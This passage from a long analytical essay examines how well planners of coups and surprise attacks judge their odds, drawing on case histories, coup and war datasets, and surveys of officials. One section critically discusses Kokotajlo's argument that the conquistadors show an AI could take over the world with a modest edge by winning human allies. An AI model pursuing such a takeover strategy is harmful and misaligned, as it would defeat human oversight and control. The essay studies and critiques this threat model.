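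Much of what historians know about the refusals comes from the officers who refused. After 21 August they had good reason to say that they had opposed the assault from the start, and some may have been waiting to see who would win. Yazov and Kryuchkov denied ever giving a final order to attack. But the forces were in place and did not attack, and that fact does not depend on the officers' accounts.

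Foreign governments' first responses suggest that they took the committee seriously. On Monday evening President François Mitterrand of France read out a letter from Yanayev on television and referred to the "new leaders". President George H. W. Bush at first called the takeover "extra-constitutional", a milder word than illegal, and described Yanayev as having a certain commitment to reform. He and his advisers did not want to ruin relations with men they might have to deal with for years. But Bush also remarked that coups can fail, and American officials soon found it odd that Yeltsin was free and the telephones were working. By Monday evening Bush had called the takeover unconstitutional, and on Tuesday he telephoned Yeltsin. John Major, the British prime minister, condemned the takeover from the first day, while the governments of Iraq and Libya welcomed it.

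Few organisations knew more about their own country's citizens than the KGB. Kryuchkov could read transcripts of his president's private conversations, yet he could not tell whether his own assault group would obey him. More surveillance might have revealed that its officers were unhappy, but it could not have revealed their decision, which they made only on the Tuesday, after they had seen the crowd and heard which other units were hesitating. Naunihal Singh's coordination account of coups would predict this difficulty, which arose even in a state with unusually few limits on spying.

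### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish army had forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. On the night of 15 July 2016, a group of officers calling itself the Peace at Home Council tried to force out another. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a US-based preacher who denied ordering the coup attempt and died in 2024. Many analysts accept that officers loyal to Gülen were at the centre of the plot but think others joined for their own reasons. The plotters expected to lose their posts in the annual round of promotions and dismissals that August.

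The general staff counted 8,651 soldiers who took part in the coup attempt, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. They had 35 aircraft, 37 helicopters, 74 tanks and three ships. Their advantage came more from their positions than from their numbers, because they included senior officers at headquarters and at an air base outside Ankara, as well as aides to the country's top generals. The government soon dismissed about 40 per cent of all generals and admirals, but it also removed people it merely distrusted, so the figure is not a measure of how many had joined.

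The plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July, when most of the country would be asleep. The table shows the approximate sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Afternoon, 15 July | An army major tells the intelligence service that officers plan to abduct its chief |
| 18:30 | The chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, grounds military aircraft and confines armoured vehicles to barracks |
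| After 21:00 | The plotters, starting about six hours early, take Akar hostage |
| 22:00 | Soldiers block the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and jets fly low over Ankara |
| 23:00 | The prime minister says on television that part of the army is acting without orders |
| 00:13, 16 July | A presenter on state television, under threat, announces that the armed forces have taken control |
| 00:25 | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan speaks on CNN Türk, a private channel |
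| 02:40 | Aircraft bomb the parliament |
| 03:20 | Erdoğan lands in Istanbul |
| 06:40 | Soldiers on one of the bridges surrender |

Erdoğan was on holiday on the south-west coast. He appeared on a mobile phone that the channel's Ankara bureau chief held up to the studio camera, and he asked people to go out into the streets and squares. For the previous twelve minutes, a viewer who had seen only state television might have believed that the army had won. Now viewers could see that the president was alive and giving orders. Mosques repeated his call through their loudspeakers. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, publicly sided with the president and said the coup was the work of a small group. Soldiers sent to capture Erdoğan reached his hotel after he had left.

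Many of the conscripts had been told they were on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. When crowds surrounded them, some learned from civilians that they were taking part in a coup, and others opened fire. The fighting killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters.

Prosecutors produced lists of officers appointed to run provinces and institutions under martial law, but these too show only preparation, not whether the plotters felt sure of success. Some of the officers in Istanbul coordinated through a WhatsApp group, and their messages are valuable because they wrote them during the night of the coup. At first they passed on orders and reported progress. Towards morning, one asked whether they should run. None of them estimated the odds of success in the messages.

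Foreign opinion provides little evidence of whether the coup was expected to succeed, because nobody abroad had been asked for a forecast. The first American reaction was a noncommittal statement from Secretary of State John Kerry that he hoped for stability, peace and continuity in Turkey. A few hours later, he and President Obama called on all parties to support the elected government. An American network also carried a false report that night that Erdoğan was seeking asylum in Germany.

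The officers carried out a different plan from the one they had originally judged. Suppose they had given the original plan, with a start at three in the morning, an 80 per cent chance of success. Once the general staff had grounded the aircraft, the officers had to choose between starting early and probable arrest. They might have given the early start only a 25 per cent chance and still preferred it. The leak was foreseeable because the plot had to trust thousands of participants. A careful planner would have included that risk in the original estimate, but nobody outside the plot knows whether these officers did.

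The official timeline also has gaps. Neither Akar nor the intelligence chief testified in person before the parliamentary inquiry, and critics still ask why several hours passed between the major's warning and any public alarm.

### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. He said the opposition parties sheltered "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea. It was a self-coup, and one of the courts that later tried his ministers called it that.

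Yoon was commander-in-chief. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, worked with him, as did the heads of the army's counter-intelligence, special warfare and capital defence commands and the chiefs of the national and Seoul police. Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police on duty for the operation. No other armed force opposed them. But the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats, more than the 151 votes needed, so it could end martial law as soon as the Assembly met, unless Yoon prevented the vote or defied it.

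A decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, but members climbed the fence, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed himself doing so (JURIST, *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol*, 2025). The first helicopters landed special forces in the grounds shortly before midnight. Citizens, staff and members barricaded the entrances while television showed the scene live (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). Soldiers broke in through windows but did not reach the chamber. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law.

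The vote was the turning point because it gave any officer who wanted to stop a lawful reason to do so. Troops began to leave the building within minutes. Yoon said nothing in public for more than three hours, and during that time nobody outside his circle could be sure he would give way. He lifted martial law at about half past four.

The soldiers were already reluctant before the vote. The special warfare commander testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the members out. His men did not do so, and Yoon denies giving the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital defence command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly, and he became something of a hero for it. Prosecutors have since indicted him for insurrection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. In April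 2025 the Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove Yoon from office. It attributed the quick end of martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

#### What Yoon expected

The finance minister received written instructions that night to find money for an emergency legislative body, which would not have needed funding if martial law was meant to end by morning. The court that convicted Yoon of insurrection also concluded, from the wording of the decree and the attempts to arrest politicians, that he meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time.

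Yoon denies that he intended this. At his appeal, he argued that he had neither the ability nor any reason to disable the Assembly for long, according to *'Insurrection leader' Yoon gets life at first trial* (Han Su-hyeon, 2026). If that were true, South Korea would not belong among these cases, because he would have achieved roughly what he wanted, a brief warning to the opposition. The finance minister's note and the decree make his claim hard to believe. But the same trial court chose life imprisonment over death partly because the plan did not look very meticulous and Yoon had tried to limit the use of force.

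A separate case suggests that his circle had doubts about the army. In October and November 2024 the military flew drones over Pyongyang. An appeal court found on 4 December 2026 that Yoon and Kim had ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create grounds for martial law. OhmyNews' *23 years for "inducing a North Korean provocation"* reports that, in the court's view, they needed a crisis to persuade the public and get the army to follow them. The judges relied partly on notes that the counter-intelligence commander had made on his phone. No armed clash followed, but Yoon declared martial law anyway. If the court is right, he acted without the crisis that his circle had thought necessary. He may have decided that he could manage without it, or he may have run out of patience. The hearings were mostly private and the court has not published its judgment, so outsiders cannot check its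 reasoning.

Few people outside the plot had a chance to predict how it would go. Some opposition politicians had warned since the summer that Yoon might declare martial law, but the government had dismissed the idea as a conspiracy theory. Yoon called eleven ministers to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several, including the prime minister, testified that he announced a decision instead of asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The declaration also surprised the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. If Yoon had consulted more people, someone might have pointed out that the opposition had 41 more votes than it needed to lift martial law.

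#### The judgments

Two years after Yoon declared martial law, the courts had still not finished with his cases. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) lists ten criminal cases against him, not all of them about that night. The table shows the three most closely connected with it, as they stood in early December 2026. The sentence in the drone case comes from Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

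| Charge against Yoon | Latest sentence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, 19 February 2026 | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027; prosecutors want the death penalty |
| Obstructing his arrest, bypassing the cabinet and falsifying the proclamation | 7 years | Final since 9 July 2026 |
| Benefiting the enemy through the drone flights | 23 years, reduced from 30 on 4 December 2026 | Decided on appeal |

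Kim received 30 years for his part in the insurrection and has also appealed. In September 2026 a court sentenced five senior commanders to terms of 9 to 18 years. By Korea JoongAng Daily's count, prosecutors have indicted 75 people over martial law, 56 of them for insurrection, and trial courts have acquitted 15 of the 56.

On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the first time on the declaration itself, in the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo. It found the declaration unconstitutional and unlawful beyond doubt, but it narrowed the crime of insurrection. A defendant must have intended to undermine the constitutional order, or at least have been willing to accept that result. Knowing that it might happen is not enough. The court held that Han should be acquitted of some of the charges and sent his case back for a new appeal ruling. Judges will now have to apply the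 same test to Yoon, so their ruling in January may show more about what he expected.

### Niger, August 2026

At about one in the morning on 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital, Niamey, seized an air base and attacked the area around the presidential palace. State television went off the air for about an hour. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had ruled the country since his own coup in 2023. Many of the mutineers had been fighting jihadists in the south and west, where the army was losing men. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that they outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held out for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps, which had 200 to 300 men in the country, gave the guard ground and air support. The Russians had their headquarters on the same base, so the mutineers must have known they were there, but may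 not have expected them to fight. There is almost no evidence of what the mutineers expected. Officials first described the events as indiscipline and only later as an attempt at destabilisation, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. allAfrica's *Au pays* noted that nobody knew the mutineers' demands, or whether they had meant to overthrow Tchiani. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, more firmly calls it an "apparent attempt to seize power" in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Even if he is right, the mutineers may have been sure of winning, or they may have acted in anger without thinking much about their chances.

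## How often coups and attacks succeed, and the ones that did

We would find some confident failures even if confident planners were usually right. The best-known count lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. If everyone who launched one had estimated a 90 per cent chance of success, and those estimates had been accurate, about 46 attempts would still have failed. To learn whether planners usually overrate their chances, we therefore need to know how many similar attempts succeeded and what their planners had expected.

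### Counting coups

The count of 457 comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count only open and illegal attempts by insiders of the state, which excludes attempts by rebels and foreign armies, as well as cases where a general merely advises a prime minister to resign. An attempt can count even if nobody dies. They exclude self-coups, so the South Korean case of 2024 would not appear. They also exclude plots and rumours, because the press misses many of them and governments invent others to justify repression.

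Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Moscow committee of 1991 removed Gorbachev for three days, so its attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking whether the plotters installed a government of their choosing, but some plotters only want to remove a leader, and their public statements are a poor guide to their aims. A coup that collapses on the ninth day still counts as a success, so the share of attempts with lasting success must be lower than the published figure.

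Powell and Thyne built their list of coup attempts by merging fourteen older lists and checking the doubtful entries against news reports. They rejected about 800 alleged coups, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened. Of the remaining 457 attempts, 227 succeeded, or 49.7 per cent. The rate was almost the same in October 2024, when the list held 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. On 29 August 2026 they tentatively added that day's events in Niger as a coup attempt and said larger updates would soon bring substantial revisions.

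The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is broader. Its February 2026 release covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Of the 880 coups attempted, 54 per cent succeeded. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the figure to 41 per cent.

A colonel whose troops are already on the road should compare himself with the 880 attempts, but one who has only begun sounding out his friends should use all 1,161 cases, since the police may arrest him before he starts. The number of conspiracies is uncertain, however. If governments invented half of the 281, the success rate across all cases would be 46 per cent. If another 281 real conspiracies went undiscovered, it would be 33 per cent.

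*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several other lists of coups. The table adds the Cline Center's newer figures to that comparison.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
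| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The agreement means less than it seems to, because the researchers borrowed from one another. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, then dropped 34 events and added 37. The Cline Center added 94 events in its 2025 release, 66 of which Powell and Thyne had discarded. The Marshalls' success rate is probably low because they count plots in which nobody openly tried to seize power, and such plots can only count as failures. When Powell and Thyne checked an earlier edition of the Marshalls' list, they rejected 124 events, about 30 per cent of them because there had been no open attempt.

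### Rank

Coups succeed half the time on average, but the rate varies widely with the rank of their leaders. Naunihal Singh sorted 471 coup attempts by their leaders' rank. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle, and captains, sergeants and private soldiers lead those from the bottom. He counted 197 attempts from the middle and bottom, leaving 274 from the top.

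Albrecht and colleagues compared success rates using a related distinction, whether the leaders belonged to the political elite, for instance as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling junta. Officers in the elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts. Officers outside it, "combat officers" in the study's terms, succeeded in 29 per cent. Some generals fall in the second group, because poor countries often have more generals than elite political positions.

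Their explanation is that elite officers can coordinate better. This fits Singh's theory, since a chief of staff who announces that the army has taken over is more believable than a captain who does. But some of the gap may come from how researchers identify coup leaders. When a coup by colonels succeeds, a senior general often joins it and becomes its public face, and a researcher working from press reports may list him as its leader.

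An observer could have used these rates to estimate a coup's chances in advance. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, a marshal, was one of the plotters, so a forecaster who knew nothing else should have put the chance of success at about three in four. The Turkish plotters of 2016 included many generals but apparently nobody from Erdoğan's governing circle, which suggests a chance closer to three in ten. Both coups failed, but by these rates the Soviet failure was the more surprising.

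### The side that starts a war

Wars are harder to count, because people disagree about who started them. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, studied the 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. They count the state that wanted to overturn the existing situation as the initiator. If both sides wanted to, the initiator is the one that first attacked in strength. Another common rule is that the initiator is the side that took the first militarised action of any kind, which would mean Poland started the Second World War. The two standard databases list different initiators for 22 of the 79 wars.

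They also took outcomes from both databases. Initiators won 61 per cent of their wars according to one and 49 per cent according to the other, for an average of 55 per cent. They lost 30 per cent, and the rest ended in draws, compromises or something unclear. The average fell steeply over time. (The figure for 1901–1945 follows from the others by subtraction.)

| Period | Wars | Won by the initiator |
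|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% |
| 1901–1945 | 24 | 52% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% |

A drop of 40 points between groups of 32 and 23 wars is unlikely to be chance, but its size depends on which wars one includes. Lindley and Schildkraut cite an older study by Wang and Ray, who looked only at wars involving great powers and found that initiators won 74 per cent in the nineteenth century and 67 per cent in the twentieth.

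Superior strength helps less than one might expect. States that started wars with at least three times their opponent's capabilities, measured by factors such as population, steel production and military spending, won 62 per cent of the time (38 wars). Weaker states that started wars won about half. This measure of capabilities leaves out morale, strategy and how badly each side wants to win, which may matter more than the factors it includes.

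Even a state that wins a war may not achieve what it fought for. *Why Nations Still Fight* (Lebow, 2025) cites Lebow's earlier research on wars since 1648 involving great powers and rising powers. The states that started these wars won only about half of them militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. The second figure is more relevant for a state that attacks to settle a dispute for good.

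These studies do not separate surprise attacks from the rest. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, collected campaigns and battles from 1914 onwards and found that attackers who achieved surprise did far better in ground taken and casualties than those who did not. But attackers who do well in the opening battles don't always win the war. Germany and Japan lost after surprising the Soviet Union and the United States in 1941, and Russia did not defeat Ukraine quickly after surprising it about where the main attack would come.

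Even a full count of surprise attacks would be hard to interpret. Weak attackers need surprise more than strong ones do, so surprise attacks may win no more often than others even though surprise helps. But when the defender discovers the preparations and the attacker calls off the operation, no war follows and historians don't count a failure, which makes surprise attacks look more successful than they are.

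Attackers seem to do better when they choose their wars carefully. In 1998 Reiter and Stam analysed the wars between states from 1816 to 1982 and found that democracies were significantly more likely to win the wars they started. One explanation is that elected leaders who fear losing office pick their wars more cautiously. Democracies also did better when they were attacked, which caution in picking wars can't explain, so they probably fight more effectively too.

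### What a success rate of one half can show

It is tempting to conclude that people who succeed half the time must be overconfident, since nobody would risk hanging on the toss of a coin. But the rate alone doesn't show what the planners expected. Suppose 50 out of 100 coups succeed. At least three different groups of plotters could have produced that result:

- All 100 thought they had an even chance, and they were right.
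- All 100 thought they had a 90 per cent chance, and they were badly wrong.
- Fifty thought they had a 90 per cent chance and 45 of them won, while the other fifty thought they had a 10 per cent chance and five of them won. Everyone judged his own chances correctly.

Plotters may have good reason to accept even odds, as they do in Capozza's model. A colonel who expects the government to dismiss and jail him anyway should accept much worse odds. If success is worth +1 to him, a failed coup −1, and waiting for the purge −0.5, he should strike at any chance above 25 per cent. The Turkish officers of 2016 faced roughly this choice between attempting a coup and waiting to be purged.

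Still, overconfidence may explain part of the rate. If plotters wait until their chance of success passes one half, their average success rate will be one half only if nearly all of them act when their chance is barely above that. Some will surely get a much better chance than they need. If their chances were spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, three-quarters of them would win. An average near one half therefore means that many plotters either accept less than even odds or overestimate their odds.

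Combat officers are the most likely to be overconfident. With a 29 per cent success rate, a coup breaks even on average only if the plotter values success about two and a half times as much as he fears failure. Some ambitious captains may value it that much, while others may have misjudged how the soldiers around them felt.

Studies of war often assume, without testing it, that attackers expected to win. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, and they treat a loss as evidence that miscalculation or misperception dominated the decision. They discuss a counterexample, Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. President Sadat may have launched it to force negotiations, without expecting a military victory. They answer that he would still have preferred to win, but preferring to win is different from expecting to, and even a well-judged gamble can lose. They do call a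 50 per cent win rate indeterminate, and see clear miscalculation only when the rate falls to about a third.

Lebow examined 88 uses of force between states since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. He argues that leaders often had the information they needed but ignored it because they wanted to believe that force would work. Many had no plan for what to do if the first stage went wrong. This is better evidence than a success rate because it rests on what leaders considered. But Lebow judged each decision to start a war knowing how the war had ended, and a risky decision looks more foolish after it has failed.

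To prove that planners were overconfident, a researcher would need forecasts they wrote down before they acted, from attempts that succeeded as well as ones that failed. The researcher could then group the forecasts by their stated chance of success and compare each group with the results. A fairly small number of forecasts would be enough if the error were large. Suppose twenty planners each claimed a 90 per cent chance and only twelve succeeded. If their forecasts were accurate and independent, twelve or fewer successes would happen only about once in 2,400 times.

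Forecasts for the plans that staffs dropped would also help, because the optimizer's curse inflates the ratings of the plans they chose. If the estimates for dropped plans were just as optimistic, the staff would have a general bias towards optimism. If they were fair on average, choosing among plans would explain more of the error. But nobody finds out whether a dropped plan would have worked, so outside experts would have to judge it.

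Nobody has assembled such a collection for coups or invasions. Plotters' later accounts of what they expected are unreliable, because those on trial have good reason to say they never expected to win or never meant to try, and those who became president have good reason to say they never doubted they would win. We therefore have only individual cases to go on, and all the ones covered so far are failures.

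### France, 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The British and the best French armies moved north into Belgium to meet what they thought was the main attack. But most of the German armour was driving through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south that the French had defended lightly. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel coast a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

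The Germans had fewer tanks and guns than the Allies, and many of their generals had expected to lose. In the autumn of 1939 Halder, the army's chief of staff, thought an offensive in the west so hopeless that he discussed a coup to prevent it. The plan then was to make the main attack in Belgium, where the Allies expected it. In February 1940 Hitler adopted a riskier plan, with the main attack through the Ardennes. Halder came to support it, but he reportedly told another general that he would keep to it even if it had only a one in ten chance of success, because nothing else could destroy the enemy.

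Outsiders were no better at predicting the result. Most foreign observers regarded the French army as one of the best in the world and expected a long war. A month before the attack, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said that Hitler had "missed the bus".

In 1914 Joffre had saved France by moving troops across the country by rail. His successor Maurice Gamelin could not do the same in 1940, because he had sent the army that might have been his reserve far north, towards the Netherlands. When Churchill asked him on 16 May where the reserve was, he said there was none. In German war games over the winter, an intelligence officer who specialised in the western armies had played the Allied commander and made him react slowly. The German plan still needed luck, because for several days vehicles were stuck in traffic jams on the narrow roads of the Ardennes, where Allied bombers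 could have done enormous damage if their commanders had sent them in time.

Halder and his colleagues doubted that the 1940 attack on France would succeed, but it did, and a year later they were sure of the attack on the Soviet Union, which failed. Two cases can't prove that confidence is a bad sign, but they show how a staff can learn the wrong lesson from a victory. Most of the Germans took the victory in 1940 as proof of how good they were. If they had remembered it as a gamble that had worked, they would have had less reason to expect the same again.

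The studies of war outcomes miss this success altogether. They count the Second World War as one war, which Germany started and lost.

### June 1967

At about 7:45 a.m. on 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked airfields across Egypt. Israel and its neighbours had been close to war for three weeks, since President Nasser moved his army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel sent all but about a dozen of its roughly 200 combat aircraft, keeping those few to defend the country. It chose an hour when the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed and many officers were still on their way to work. By the end of the day Egypt had lost about 300 aircraft. Without air cover its army in Sinai collapsed, and within six days Israel had also defeated Jordan and Syria.

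The Israeli air force had prepared this attack for years. Its pilots had practised on mock airfields, and its ground crews had learned to refuel and rearm an aircraft within minutes, so that it could fly several missions in a morning. The generals were confident and pressed the government to act, but the ministers were much less sure. Officials prepared for heavy civilian losses, and Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, collapsed from strain in late May and was incapacitated for about a day.

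Informed outsiders predicted this war correctly. In late May the CIA told President Johnson that Israel could defend itself against attacks on all fronts at once, or hold three fronts while it attacked successfully on the fourth. Days later Israel's intelligence service gave the Americans a much gloomier estimate. The CIA concluded that the Israelis were exaggerating the danger to get American help, an example of Fearon's point that governments can have reasons to misstate their own strength.

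The victory did not settle the conflict, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 to recover the land they had lost. The 1967 war is a clear success if judged by military results, but it is harder to classify if judged, as Lebow does, by whether the winner achieved its political goals.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have conquered much larger opponents. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three such conquests to argue against the idea that an AI would need overwhelming power to take over the world.

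**Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés entered its capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then marched back to the coast and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allies from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and captured the city.

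**Francisco Pizarro** reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. The Spaniards governed through captive and puppet rulers for years while they put down rebellions.

**Afonso de Albuquerque** set out to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control trade between Asia and Europe. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

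Kokotajlo argues that all three had better technology than their opponents, though not vastly better. He thinks they also had an edge in strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had already spent decades conquering islands and ports, while their victims had never met anyone like them. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves throughout. He reasons that if people could do this, an AI might take over with a modest advantage and no miraculous weapons, perhaps even as the adviser to one human faction that defeats the others.

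Kokotajlo's talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey him by beating one rival at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, and people come to expect that others will follow him. Singh describes coups similarly, but a plotter has one night to persuade the garrisons, while Cortés had two years.

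#### Disease

The most common objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of smallpox and other European diseases. Matthew Barnett and another reader raised it, and Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He says disease played no part in Afonso's conquests. He also argued that even if an epidemic cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, the invaders would still have beaten an opponent about a thousand times their size. His critics answered that a state that loses nine people in ten has no chain of command left, so it loses much more than 90 per cent of its strength.

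Both sides of that exchange use too high a figure. The native population of Mexico fell by something like 90 per cent, but over about a century, and most of the deaths came after the conquest. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán in the autumn of 1520, a few months before the final siege, and within weeks it killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. Cortés had already captured one emperor and lost the city by then, so disease may well explain how he retook the city, but it cannot explain how he first got in.

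#### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 99 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlán was native. The Tlaxcalans, the Spaniards' most important allies, had fought the Aztecs for generations and could reasonably have seen the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries in their own war. In Peru, the Spaniards depended on Andean troops to survive the siege of Cuzco in 1536. On this view, a large native coalition did the conquering, and a small group of foreigners ended up in charge of it.

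Kokotajlo would accept most of that description, since he credits the conquistadors with skill at winning allies. But the objection does limit the comparison, because Cortés needed a population that was already divided and willing to fight for him. Without the Tlaxcalans, he would have had 500 men and no way home. Kokotajlo can still fairly ask his critics why no local ruler played the Spaniards, who were also divided, off against one another and won.

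#### The choice of cases

The third objection is that Kokotajlo picked famous winners. He answers that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a generation can't be a coincidence. He went looking for a third case because he expected one to exist, and had never heard of Afonso until the day he wrote the essay. He also says the winners didn't come from a long list of failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas.

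That last claim is too generous. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If those parties count as failures, the success rate is between 14 and 25 per cent. Some of these expeditions were serious attempts at conquest. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched about 300 men inland. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had helped Pizarro capture the Inca emperor, took some 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539 and died there without conquering anything.

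Afonso's record is also more mixed than the essay suggests. The essay says he had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed that year to take Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. The Portuguese were routed when they attacked Calicut in 1510, and he was badly wounded.

How much this matters depends on what the cases are meant to prove. Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, and one genuine example is enough to show that. The cases are very weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, and they can't show that the conquerors judged their chances well. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, so he had no basis for a forecast. His letters to the king are poor evidence of what he expected, because he wrote them to justify an expedition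 that his superiors had forbidden.

### Could anyone have told beforehand?

Confidence does not separate the successes from the failures.

| Attack | Planners beforehand | Informed outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against France, 1940 | Divided, many pessimistic | Expected a long war | Won in six weeks |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | Very confident | Expected a quick German victory | Failed |
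| Israel against Egypt, 1967 | Generals confident, ministers anxious | Expected an Israeli victory | Won in six days |
| Russia against Kyiv, 2022 | Very confident | Expected a quick Russian victory | Failed |

For each plan, it is better to ask what the defender would have left if the opening moves worked. In 1967 Egypt could not replace 300 aircraft within a week. In 1940 France had no reserve to send to Sedan. The Soviet Union lost whole armies at the frontier in 1941 and raised new ones, and Ukraine called up thousands of former soldiers within days. The Israelis could estimate this fairly well in advance, because aircraft stand on known airfields and can be counted in photographs. The Germans tried to estimate it in 1941 and missed more than a hundred existing Soviet divisions. Their success in 1940 was partly luck, since Gamelin could have kept his reserve where it was.

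The Israelis could also rehearse the part of the plan on which everything else depended, because flying to an airfield and bombing the runway is much the same in practice as in war. No one can rehearse the collapse of a foreign government. Asking whether the crucial part of the plan could be rehearsed would have raised the right doubts about the invasions of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Ukraine in 2022, but it would also have raised doubts about the invasion of France in 1940, which succeeded. The German plan for France needed the French government to give up after losing its best armies, and it did, whereas Stalin's government fought on after losing far more men.

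The conquistadors' success seems to have depended most on how centralised their target was. Cortés and Pizarro each attacked an empire ruled by one man and captured him. The same methods worked badly where power was scattered. The Spaniards needed about twenty years to establish themselves in Yucatán, which was divided among dozens of small Maya states, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. In 1519, an observer who knew enough about both the Aztecs and the Spaniards might have seen that a centralised empire with resentful subjects was vulnerable, but there was no such observer on either side of the Atlantic.

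These explanations all come from people who already knew the results, and anyone who compares a handful of attacks can find a feature that the winners share. The counts of coups and wars are less prone to this problem because they include losers as well as winners. They are too coarse to pick out individual winners, but they suggest a ceiling on the odds a planner can claim from them alone. Elite officers succeeded in 76 per cent of their coups, initiators in 73 per cent of nineteenth-century wars, and attackers with three times their opponent's strength in 62 per cent. A planner who claims a 95 per cent chance is therefore claiming to know something that makes his plan much more likely to succeed than others like it. As evidence, the Israeli air force had years of rehearsals and a count of the aircraft on each runway, while the Russian planners of 2022 had opinion surveys and their agents'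 promises.

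## Experiments and surveys on how well planners judge their chances

Researchers cannot rerun the invasion of 1941, but they can stage small conflicts in a laboratory and test how well officials judge other uncertain questions. These tests help separate failures caused by misjudgement, which a better planner might avoid, from failures that would have happened anyway.

### A survey of national security officials

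Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports the largest test of this kind. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest came from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Together they made 63,130 judgements.

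Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about the present, for example whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

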